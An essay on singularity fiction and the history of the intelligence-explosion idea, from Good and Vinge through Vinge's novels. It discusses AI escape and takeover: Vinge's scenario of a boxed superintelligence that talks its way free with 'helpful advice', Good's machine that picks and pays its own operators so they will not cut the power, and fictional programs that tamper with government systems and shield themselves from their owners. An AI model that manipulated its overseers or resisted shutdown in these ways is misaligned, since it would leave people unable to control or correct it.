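# Science fiction about a technological singularity that people are not ready for

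## What is a singularity story, and where did the idea come from?

A singularity story is fiction in which machines (or, less often, altered people) become more intelligent than human beings, and the change that follows goes beyond what anyone can understand or control. The name comes from the technological singularity, an idea that the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published in 1983 and argued at length in 1993. Vinge had been writing stories about superhuman minds since the 1960s. Other novelists and film-makers later took up the idea, and AI researchers now use much the same form to write step-by-step scenarios of the near future, with a date for each step.

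The Singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of the future stop working. One way to reach it is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent successors. A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The three terms have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A superintelligence could exist without an intelligence explosion if it never built a more intelligent successor, as in several of the older stories.

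None of this requires a conscious machine, although Vinge's description of computers that "wake up" suggests otherwise. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine can reshape the world to suit its preferences without being conscious. The best chess programs already pursue a goal, and no one supposes that they feel anything.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, a mathematical singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, and theoretical models predict such a point at the centre of a black hole. Vinge borrowed the idea of a model breaking down, but nothing in his version has to become infinite. He told *Wired* in 1995 that he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark kept in Elon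 University's collection of predictions about the internet.

### Older stories of successors

The fear that machines will replace people is much older than the computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and ought to destroy every machine while they could. In Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), as Time's *The Mind in the Machine* retells it, the citizens set up a museum of old machines and abandon their inventions there. Butler expected machines to overtake people "in the course of ages", which would give people time to respond.

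Later writers gave people no escape. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines learn to design their own offspring and the human race dies out. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of this early fiction, places Wright in Butler's tradition because he treated the takeover as the next stage of evolution, which only a war destructive enough to wreck the world's machinery could have prevented.

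Superhuman intelligence also entered English fiction separately, in a story without machines. J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is about Victor Stott, the son of a famous cricketer, who is born with an enormous head and an unnerving stare. His father leaves the family, and the boy educates himself in the local landlord's library and eventually dies. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in his 2025 introduction to the MIT Press reissue, treats the book as the first novel about superintelligence. In the long extracts printed by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he mostly explains why nobody wrote such a novel sooner. For centuries Europeans pictured a fixed ladder of beings, with humans above animals and below angels. Darwin's readers came to think of evolution as a line along which a species could travel, whatever Darwin himself meant. Then Francis Galton proposed in 1869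 that intelligence could be measured, and by 1905 Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for measuring it in children. Chiang thinks writers needed both ideas before they could imagine a being that was further along the line than humans but not supernatural.

Chiang reads the novel as horror, a warning about knowing too much. William Shaw, who reviewed the reissue for Strange Horizons, thinks the horror lies in the father's neglect. In both readings, the novel is about one superior mind in a world that does not change. A Singularity requires a superior mind to make another, but Victor builds no successor, and the village goes on without him.

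### The intelligence explosion

Histories of the idea usually begin with a sentence from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Later writers have read more into the sentence than it supports. It is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, and it does not mention machines or intelligence. It comes right after a worry of von Neumann's that people might one day lose interest in science. In December 1957, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline. Vinge, who later made the sentence famous, admitted that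 von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

Von Neumann came nearer to the mechanism in lectures he gave in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He supposed that automata, or self-operating machines, have a critical level of complexity. Below it, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. Above it, each machine can build one more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Two years later, Alan Turing warned that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him adding that even if people kept the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled.

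The full argument belongs to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked beside Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* dates it to 1965, but Good had been making it for years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already had a machine designing a better machine, an "explosion", and an outcome of either utopia or extermination. The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs like this:

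1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in their turn, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
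5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps two and three follow easily from the definition, but the fourth does not. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better the new machine will be or how soon it will arrive. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the gains may shrink until the process stalls. Good wrote "unquestionably" at this point, which is too strong. He had been more careful in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but conceded that it might have one. An editor of the book containing the essay added a note that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good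 artificial mind would make no progress on them for a long time.

In 1962, Good also described how people might get the first machine. He thought the hard part was building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, people could build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was saying only that it was more likely than not to happen before the century ended, which it did not.

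The proviso in step five matters more to fiction than the rest of the argument. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually cut it. They also leave out the first sentence of Good's paper, which makes human survival depend on building such a machine early. Good's position looks precarious when both are restored, because people need the machine to survive, don't know how to control it, and must hope it will explain how. But if people can trust the machine to explain that, they already have it under control in the way that matters.

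Good knew that controlling such a machine would be a problem. In 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he considered the suggestion that someone should stand ready to cut the power. He answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men who wouldn't fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. By 1998 he had reversed his position, writing in a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers that "survival" in his famous first sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

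Good acknowledged that science fiction had already raised the worry. In two sentences that most quotations omit, he called it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the key passage in full.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge looked at the argument from the human side, first in a one-page opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page and credits it with the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge argued there that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared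 the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Good had asked what the machine would do next, and Vinge argued that people living before the transition cannot know.

He made the full case at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
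- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Any of them would end in what Vinge called the Post-Human era. Posthumans are descendants or creations of humanity that no longer have human limits. A singularity story therefore doesn't need a robot or even a computer. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, which Vinge cites, the change is biological and takes hours. Vinge had hopes for intelligence amplification, his term for making people more intelligent by joining them to computers. He thought this would be easier than building a mind from scratch. He had also expected it to be safer, but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed that it was. Amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite",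 and a mind built from scratch might well be gentler than one shaped by millions of years of violent evolution.

Three of the four routes depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his timetable on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. The critic Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for spending thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that window remain.

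Vinge expected such violent change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. This argument rests on one case, and Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies to offer.

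He then drew a distinction that he thought most writers on the subject had missed. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs faster, while *strong superhumanity* is a fundamentally better kind of mind. He thought the difference was profound, and asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Weak superhumanity is comparatively easy to write about because a fast person is still a person. Strong superhumanity might mean minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit the problem, and our ordinary sense of self doesn't help us imagine that.

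Writers remember the essay for its complaint about what the Singularity does to science fiction. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the Singularity coming before anyone else, because those who write "hard" science fiction try to predict in detail what technology will do. They had begun to see "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could place unimaginable changes millions of years away, but writers who extrapolated honestly now reached them within decades. They had to explain the absence of superhuman minds even in a story about an empire within one solar system. In a later revision of the essay, Vinge admitted that he and his colleagues have a "bag of tricks" for keeping such machines away from their plots.

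### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Much of the 1993 essay deals with obvious replies, such as the suggestion that people could lock the machine up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining the device, examining its results, and using them safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he said, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thought take about two and a half minutes of the masters' time. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks, but three weeks of the masters' time would give it more than fifty thousand years to think.

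The scene is powerful largely because it needs only weak superhumanity. It does assume that the masters act on the prisoner's advice. They would be much safer if they ignored all of it, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. The lock therefore matters far less than the builders' wish to get something out of the machine, which is the weak point Vinge found.

A second kind of confinement would put rules into the machine's mind, as Isaac Asimov did with the laws of his fictional robots. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, and that competitors would build one without them. Another option is a ban. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, machines in the likeness of the human mind are prohibited after a "Butlerian Jihad", a name that alludes to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Vinge did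 not believe such a ban would work in real life. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, each advance in automation brings such great economic, military and artistic advantages that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

Two of his three replies therefore depend on competition, which he asserted without giving a historical case. A reader who believes that rival states can keep an agreement has no reason to accept either reply. He wasn't entirely fatalistic. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off, and thought people were free to choose the initial conditions, though perhaps unable to tell which choices would help. He also allowed that it might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude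 less powerful than a brain. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful computers in which no mind ever emerged.

### How a singularity story differs from a robot uprising

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the robot revolt, in which artificial workers grow in power and exterminate the human race, sparing one man. The people in an uprising story may lose, but they know what is happening to them. The robots resent their masters, or want freedom or the planet, and people can understand these motives because they share them. The characters can plan a defence or offer terms, and the audience can follow the fighting.

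The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, objected that this picture is implausible. It regarded machines that spontaneously develop a primate's resentment of low status as science fiction. It thought machines were more likely to endanger people without malice, by using resources that humans need to survive. This objection is fair, but it concerns the machines' motives, while a singularity story depends on whether people can understand the machines. If the characters understand an indifferent machine, they can still be in an uprising story, or something close to one. In a singularity story, no human character can correctly explain what the machines are doing, and why, in time for the explanation to be useful.

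Many works are borderline cases. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, a contest that newspaper readers of the time would have recognised. Then one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet, which brings the book closer to Vinge's idea of a singularity.

### The "not ready" premise

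Nearly all of these stories contain a claim that superhuman machines arrive before people can understand or govern them. Call it the "not ready" premise. Authors often just state it, or have a scientist state it in the last chapter, as though unreadiness were a single condition like being asleep. It helps to ask three things about any given story:

1. What warning did people have?
2. What could they not understand?
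3. Who could have acted but did not?

This test is the report's own, not a critic's. The questions are separate because a story can answer one well and another badly. *Erewhon* includes a warning, but people act on it, so the story doesn't fit the premise, and Butler uses the result for satire. A story in which a machine appears from nowhere and kills everyone in a night doesn't answer the first and third questions, because its victims are unready only in the way anyone is unready for a meteorite. If the characters understand everything and simply lose, the story is a war story.

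The same questions apply to Vinge's essay. He listed warnings: automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. People could not understand strong superhumanity. His answer to the third question, about responsibility, is the weakest, since competition excuses nearly everybody. But he also imagined the moment itself, in which the researchers say, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters." It is the best piece of fiction in the essay. The researchers had general warnings but no specific ones, and they didn't understand the system they were adjusting, though they were the people in control of it.

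How convincing a scene like that is doesn't depend on how likely the event is. Good's date of 1978 passed without the event, but his argument can still drive a plot. A novel that names the right year can still be unconvincing if the machine wins only because every character is a fool. The likelihood of the event depends on evidence about computers, brains and governments, which a novelist can use but can't create by writing well. Vinge's startled researchers will still sound like people who work in a laboratory, even if neurons turn out to be as powerful as his pessimists supposed and nothing ever wakes up.

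## How did Vernor Vinge write about minds he said could not be described?

Vinge ran into the problem at the start of his career, about sixteen years before he had a name for it. He wanted to write about a man who becomes far more intelligent through a link to a computer. His younger sister persuaded him to put that idea aside and give the link to a chimpanzee instead. That story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine edited by John W. Campbell.

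The chimpanzee lives in a secret government laboratory, where a computer link has raised him to roughly human intelligence. Mark Olson, in his career survey *Singularity: Vernor Vinge*, points out that the chimpanzee only wants to use it to read. The critic who writes The Alexandrian compares the link to a search engine plugged into the brain, which lets him look up secrets in the files of the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the FBI almost as easily as he can remember his own past.

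Vinge could write this story because the link makes the chimpanzee far more intelligent but only brings him to about the reader's level. His thoughts are therefore no harder to write than a bookish teenager's. The reader can then work out what the same link would do for a person. Vinge told Strange Horizons that the end of the story mentions some of the consequences of what he later called a singularity.

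He then went back to the amplified human and offered that story to Campbell, who turned it down. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes the rejection as Vinge gives it in his story collection: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell was right that a writer can't set down reasoning he is incapable of. But he can still describe what a superhuman mind does, what the people near it believe is happening, or the last hour before it appears. He can even imitate some of the difference by spending a month working out what his character sees in a second, though this only works for a mind that is faster than a human one (Vinge's weak superhumanity), not for a better kind of mind.

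Vinge came to hold an even stronger version of Campbell's view. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he imagined bringing Mark Twain forward to the twenty-first century. Twain would catch up in a day or two and probably have a very good time, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. A friend in robotics told Vinge that he accepted all of this except the unintelligibility, because the change would make sense to anyone whose intelligence was rising with it, and he intended to be one of those people. The friend had a point. The far side of the Singularity is unintelligible to those who stay behind, so it matters a great deal where a novelist puts his characters. The Alexandrian treats Vinge's whole career as a series of solutions to this problem.

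### *True Names*: two people go up and come back

Roger Pollack, the main character of Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), becomes more intelligent during the story. He writes interactive novels for a living and is secretly Mr. Slippery, one of a circle of hackers who call themselves warlocks and experience the world's computer networks as a fantasy landscape, the Other Plane. A warlock's "true name" is his legal identity, and anyone who learns it has power over him. Federal agents learn Pollack's and force him to hunt another figure on the networks, the Mailman, who never talks in real time and usually takes a day or two to answer.

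The agents have reason to be frightened. For thirty years the government has handed more and more of its planning to programs, and somebody has been changing them. Officials found out only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and the paper no longer matched the computers. In the departments that investigators can check directly, about thirty percent of the decision programs show tampering, and they can't tell who benefits. The warning works well in the story because it is a small, dull discrepancy found in an outdated office.

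In *True Names*, Pollack and another warlock, Erythrina, receive federal access codes and then take far more than the agents intended. Within minutes they seize processors across North America, Europe and Asia, and then they break into the military's systems. At first the flood of data nearly destroys them. They survive by making the captured computers sort it before it reaches their minds, much as parts of the brain sort input from the senses. After that, Pollack is aware of every flight under air traffic control and every cheque that anyone cashes. Vinge compares Pollack's old human self to "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

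In these pages, Vinge depicts greater minds almost entirely through breadth and speed. When he needs a mind that is better in kind, he mentions it without describing it. Erythrina's smile, for example, is deep with new meanings, but he doesn't supply any of them. The limits of this method show most clearly after the battle, in a conversation that two decent people of ordinary intelligence could have had. The pair control every connected computer near Earth and discuss whether to keep that control. Erythrina's simulations show that they would have to destroy four cities, maybe six, and set up a secret police, and would end up worse than the existing government, so they decide to give it up.

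The descent is more convincing. Vinge can't describe Pollack's mind at its most powerful, so he shows that Pollack can't describe it afterwards either. Pollack gives up his powers one at a time, and Vinge compares him to a lobotomy patient who only vaguely realises what he has lost. Months later, the authorities still let him do limited work on the Other Plane, but even that becomes a blur when he disconnects. He feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane might be feeling, and his mind during the battle was as far again beyond that.

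Erythrina works out from the wreckage that the Mailman began as an NSA program. About ten years earlier, a team at the agency tried to automate the protection of computer systems by writing a small kernel of code that would live inside larger systems and grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. The managers saw the resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and cancelled the project. Someone left a copy behind, and it grew for years, protecting the system from everybody, including its owners.

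The Mailman was slow to answer because it was a program that needed hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness. In several years of running, it had accumulated only fifteen or twenty hours of self-awareness. Erythrina and the agents wrongly suspected aliens, because a long delay suggests a long distance. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, but the machine he had written about twelve years earlier came close to taking over the world while thinking much more slowly than the people hunting it.

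Unreadiness is so believable in *True Names* because a sensible belief misleads the warlocks. They think no program can pass for a person for long, since a few minutes of conversation will expose its lack of imagination. Their experience supports this, but they have never met a program that refuses to converse in real time, and they don't ask why this one refuses. Vinge mentions the delay in the first scene, so an attentive reader has the clue as early as Pollack does.

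People also had chances to act. The NSA managers recognised the danger and cancelled the project, but didn't make sure every copy was gone. Erythrina finds this easy to believe because she had seen thousands of megabytes slip "between the cracks" of the databases on a defence project of her own.

Erythrina turns out to be Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who began as a keypunch operator and has already had one stroke. She has adapted the kernel to take on her own personality, and each time she connects she moves a little more of herself into it. Pollack had set out for her flat with a gun in case she had become a new Mailman, but the teenagers who police her building took it from him at the stairs. She tells him that he could probably still stop her, and waits. He shakes his head and thanks God that it was her. Vinge seems to mean this as a happy ending, even though one man has decided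 for the whole human race because he likes his friend. Meanwhile, the government's eavesdroppers are listening to a conversation she has faked.

### *Marooned in Realtime*: the people who missed it

No character in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) becomes superhuman, because they were all away when the singularity happened. They have machines that create "bobbles", spherical fields in which time stands still, so anyone inside comes out unaged when the bobble bursts, perhaps centuries later. People whose bobbles burst after a certain date in the twenty-third century find an Earth with no human beings and only ambiguous clues about where they went. A couple, Yelén and Marta Korolev, have spent fifty million years collecting the survivors to restart civilisation.

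The hero, Wil Brierson, is a detective who was investigating a routine theft when somebody shut him in a bobble for ten thousand years. He will never see his wife and children again. During the group's next jump forward, a saboteur alters the Korolevs' computers so that Marta is left outside, cut off from all advanced technology, and she dies alone on the empty planet. Brierson has to find the saboteur, and as he interviews the suspects he also asks them what they think became of the human race.

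A murder mystery suits Vinge's purpose because fictional detectives reconstruct events that nobody admits to having seen. He also gives Brierson physical evidence, the suspects' equipment. The "low-techs" left Earth's history early and have roughly the technology of the late twenty-first century. The "high-techs" left later and have spaceships, machines that respond to thought, medicine that prevents death from old age, and private arsenals larger than those of whole twentieth-century countries. Even among the high-techs, a slightly later departure means much better equipment. A reader can put the characters in order of departure and see the gaps in technology widen, but has to imagine how the trend continues after the last departure.

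One character does this explicitly, in a passage that Raulerson (2013), in the *Introduction* to his study of singularity fiction, quotes at length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years.
2. From the nineteenth century on, people extrapolated the trends and got absurd answers, such as men on the moon, which then came true.
3. By 2200, people could increase human intelligence itself, and intelligence is the basis of all progress.
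4. By the middle of that century, people could probably achieve any goal that they could state without contradicting themselves.
5. Fifty years later there would still be goals, but nobody from an earlier time could understand them.

It is therefore absurd, the character concludes, to talk of an extinction. What happened was a Singularity, where extrapolation breaks down.

Raulerson thinks that humanity must have risen to some higher form of existence, because Vinge dismisses the other explanations his characters propose, which are alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. The plot doesn't establish this. Della Lu, a high-tech who spent most of nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone, found two other civilisations that had vanished in a similar way, but no definite proof of the cause. Her discovery makes an accident peculiar to Earth less likely, but it fits the possibility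 that something killed these civilisations as well as it fits an ascent. Brierson's usual method of eliminating suspects can't settle the matter either, because it requires a complete list of suspects, and according to the theory the true answer may be something that no one present is able to think of. The character's extrapolation gives a good reason to expect something strange in the twenty-third century, but no reason to think that anybody survived it.

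In this novel, anyone who could read a graph had centuries of warning. No one left understands what happened, because the people who might have understood are gone. Vinge says very little about who could have acted. No one in the book knows whether the last people on Earth argued about slowing down, or whether they could have done it at any one moment. He partly makes up for this through the Korolevs, whose ultimate aim is to rebuild civilisation until it can have its own Singularity. They see the Singularity as something they missed and want to catch up with, and by that view the people who stayed human were unlucky.

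### *A Fire Upon the Deep*: a border in space

Vinge's next solution was to change the laws of nature. He told Lightspeed that his "zones of thought" were an attempt to get around the limits that the Singularity imposes on science-fiction writers, and he cheerfully admitted that the idea rests on a magical assumption. He first used it in the novella "The Blabber" (1988) and built *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) around it. In these stories, a mind's possible intelligence depends on where in the galaxy it is:

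- In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic centre, even human-level intelligence is impossible.
- In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, people can think, but they can't build true artificial intelligence or travel faster than light.
- In the Beyond, ships travel faster than light and automation works well, but superhuman minds are still impossible.
- In the Transcend, at the outer edge, there are superhuman minds, which the people of the Beyond call Powers.

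Most writers of space adventure leave superhuman machines out. Vinge made their absence part of the physics of his universe, and his characters know about it. He said that without the zones, he could have fitted such different kinds of story into one universe only by spreading them out over time. The wall he saw across the future becomes a border in space, and people can live next to it for generations. The Alexandrian describes the civilisations at the top of the Beyond as held artificially on the brink. A civilisation that moves into the Transcend practically falls over the edge.

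The novel opens with the narrator wondering how to describe what is happening and admitting, "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." A human civilisation, Straumli Realm, has sent researchers just across the border to study a newly discovered archive of data. As a precaution, they work far from home, on a local network they believe is safe. The archive contains a dormant superintelligence, which the characters later call the Blight. The researchers unknowingly wake it, and it gradually takes over the laboratory. Two lesser minds that arose in a similar way try to help the humans before it reaches its full strength. By the time the researchers recognise the danger, they can only run. The Blight destroys the ship carrying most of the adults, but a second ship escapes with one family and many children in cold sleep.

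The precautions would have worked against most dangers. They fail here because the researchers are bringing the Blight to life themselves, on machines they don't fully understand, and because any check they might run depends on a laboratory that it is already taking over. Stronger containment would not have stopped it, but leaving the archive shut would have, and the researchers could have chosen to do that. They also had plenty of warning, since everyone in the Beyond knows what lives across the border, which is also why an archive from there is valuable. Vinge addresses warning, understanding and action within a few pages, in his best account of how competent people could release such a danger.

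After the prologue, the Powers appear mainly through their effects and through rumour. Much of the rumour reaches the reader as messages on an interstellar network that its users sometimes call the Net of a Million Lies. Vinge modelled it on Usenet, the discussion system that many of his first readers were using in 1992. Some users of the network claim that the Blight spreads through human beings, and fanatics who believe this destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Vinge thus shows a whole society that is unready, since the warning about the Blight gets out and people who misunderstand it commit genocide.

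A second Power, Old One, reconstructs a man named Pham Nuwen from a wrecked spaceship to serve as its agent. Pham can't tell whether his memories are real. When the Blight kills Old One, the dying Power forces information into Pham's head and nearly kills him too. As in *True Names*, Vinge presents a superhuman mind through a human being who can't explain what is in his head.

Pham defeats the Blight with a device the fugitives smuggled out of the laboratory. It pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, into regions where the Blight had been able to think. Trillions die as thousands of civilisations lose the technology they depend on. Vinge is consistent in letting nobody outwit the Blight, because his premise would fail if a clever captain could do so. But the solution comes from superhuman minds and depends on imaginary physics, so it doesn't suggest what people might do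 in a universe without zones.

Vinge wrote two more novels in this universe, and each removes a different part of the problem. He told Salon (1999) that *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set in a universe where computers can't improve beyond a certain level and very large software problems have no solution. He thought that most people at the time believed they lived in a universe like that. The whole story takes place in the Slow Zone, and none of the characters knows that zones exist. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes that they plan where to go next and choose the wrong direction. Readers of the earlier book can see the mistake, so for once the reader understands more than the characters.

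In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the Blight is still coming, and the young refugees try to prepare the inhabitants of their new planet to resist it. They have a warning and at least some time to act on it. The Encyclopedia describes the book as inconclusive, and Vinge called it a little disappointing that the story never gets into space.

### *Rainbows End*: stopping before the event

Vinge set *Rainbows End* (2006) in San Diego in 2025, a year that most of his readers could expect to see. He had already tried out the setting in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) and "Synthetic Serendipity" (2004). The Alexandrian, writing before the novel appeared, noticed how modest their predictions were. People have computers in their clothes and wear contact lenses that lay images over whatever they look at. Almost every object is on a network.

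Robert Gu, a world-famous poet with a vicious temper, is recovering from Alzheimer's disease thanks to a new treatment. He has always disliked technology, but he has to go back to school among teenagers to learn how to live in this world. Gu is in the position of Mark Twain in Vinge's comparison. Everything baffles and offends him, but he learns, so the reader knows that the Singularity hasn't happened yet.

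Elsewhere in the plot, there may be a mind of the kind Vinge said could not be described. Intelligence officers from India, Japan and the European Union are investigating a new mind-control technology, and they employ a brilliant stranger who appears to them as a cartoon rabbit. They don't know whether Rabbit is one person, a group or a machine, and Vinge never quite settles it. The head of the Indian service, Alfred Vaz, is secretly developing the technology himself. Shaun Farrell, who interviewed Vinge in 2006, described the plot as partly about Vaz's attempt to save the world. Vaz fears that technology will soon give terrible weapons to anybody who wants them, and he has concluded that someone will have to control what people want.

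MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* highlights two of this society's defences: the "Secure Hardware Environment", a supposedly unhackable foundation for everything online, and the certificate authorities that vouch for people's identities among crowds of false ones. When the officers finally turn on Rabbit, they cancel the certificates it relies on, and a good part of the network starts to fail too. This gives them a kind of off switch, but it is a damaging one, and they use it late because Rabbit has been so useful until then.

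In *Rainbows End*, Vinge is very good on why warnings don't work. Rabbit's abilities are alarming, but there is always an explanation that doesn't require a superhuman mind, such as a team of clever people or a rival government. Each officer knows part of the story and has a reason to keep it from the others. The novel doesn't show whether these people would have coped, because Vinge ends it before anything arrives that would test them.

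Vinge knew the story was unfinished. He told Locus that it "certainly cries out for a sequel", but thought that waiting ten years to write one might be a good idea. He had not published one when he died in March 2024, nine months before the year in which the book is set.

### Is this a way of avoiding the subject?

Raulerson, in *Two Posthumanisms, Three Singularities*, criticizes Vinge for treating the Singularity as inevitable while claiming to be powerless to describe it or face what it means. He sees Vinge's novels as conventional hard science fiction that presents the Singularity as a plain extrapolation from existing trends. He contrasts Vinge with the novelists Rudy Rucker and Charles Stross, who "grab hold of the premise with both hands and hang on for dear ...". The criticism seems fair, since Vinge's claim excuses him from showing something he is so certain will happen.

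The novels treat the Singularity as slightly less inevitable than Raulerson suggests. The Mailman exists only because someone left a copy of a cancelled program behind, and Pollack could have stopped Erythrina. Yet Pollack reflects that every race must arrive at such a point in its history, and for him only who is in charge when it comes depends on luck. Vinge thought that a writer with a theory about the future should also work out a future in which the theory fails. He gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?" and told Lightspeed that its ideas lay behind *A Deepness in the Sky*. But to keep the Singularity out of that book, he had to alter the physics of the galaxy, and superhuman minds appear wherever the altered physics permits them. *Rainbows End* is the only one of these books in which ordinary people in an ordinary universe might still avoid the Singularity, and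 there it just hasn't happened yet.

The charge of powerlessness is fair to most of these works, but not to *True Names*, which spends many pages inside an enlarged mind. Readers finish the novels without knowing what a Power wants, or what the vanished people of *Marooned in Realtime* would have found satisfying. Raulerson is also right that the forms are conventional. Vinge wrote a hacker thriller, a murder mystery, a space adventure and a spy story, and all but the hacker thriller were already old forms.

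There is a good defence of Vinge's method, at least for stories about people who are not ready. Their unreadiness comes before the singularity, among human beings, so a writer can make it believable without describing what comes after. The mismatched paper records, the misread delay and the careful laboratory all belong to that earlier period. Vinge could show how the researchers woke the Blight without knowing what it thinks.

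His method requires readers to take the superhuman part on trust, and they can't easily tell a mind beyond description from an author's bluff. Raulerson discusses a short story about this doubt, Robert R. Chase's "Soldier of the Singularity" (2008). In a war between humans and robots, an AI that has named itself "The Singularity" claims to be the next stage of evolution. A psychiatrist interviews a captured killer machine that believes the AI has wiped and replaced its human mind. The machine turns out to be a traumatised teenage girl inside a metal shell, and the AI's claims are a hoax.

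Writers who depict the Singularity directly have the same difficulty, but later in the book. Vinge called Stross's *Accelerando* probably the most courageous attempt to walk through the Singularity, and added that by the time the story reached the 2070s, Stross no longer seriously claimed that the real Singularity would be like that.

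## How do other writers show a mind that readers cannot follow?

Most writers keep someone of roughly human intelligence between the reader and the superhuman mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the usual ways of doing this, for authors who regard such a mind as incomprehensible by definition:

- Show the effect on animals. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), a cat and assorted rodents grow intelligent ahead of the human characters. Vinge's chimpanzee belongs here too.
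- Use characters with an intellectual disability, as in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), or people who are immune to the change, as in Greg Bear's *Blood Music*.
- Put the event before the story begins, as Charles Stross does in *Singularity Sky* (2003), or skip over it, as Vinge did in *Marooned in Realtime*.
- Stop before it happens, as in Warwick Collins's *Computer World* (1993) and David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005).
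- Build the story around an unusual posthuman whom today's readers can sympathise with. Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) has five teenagers who form a single mind.

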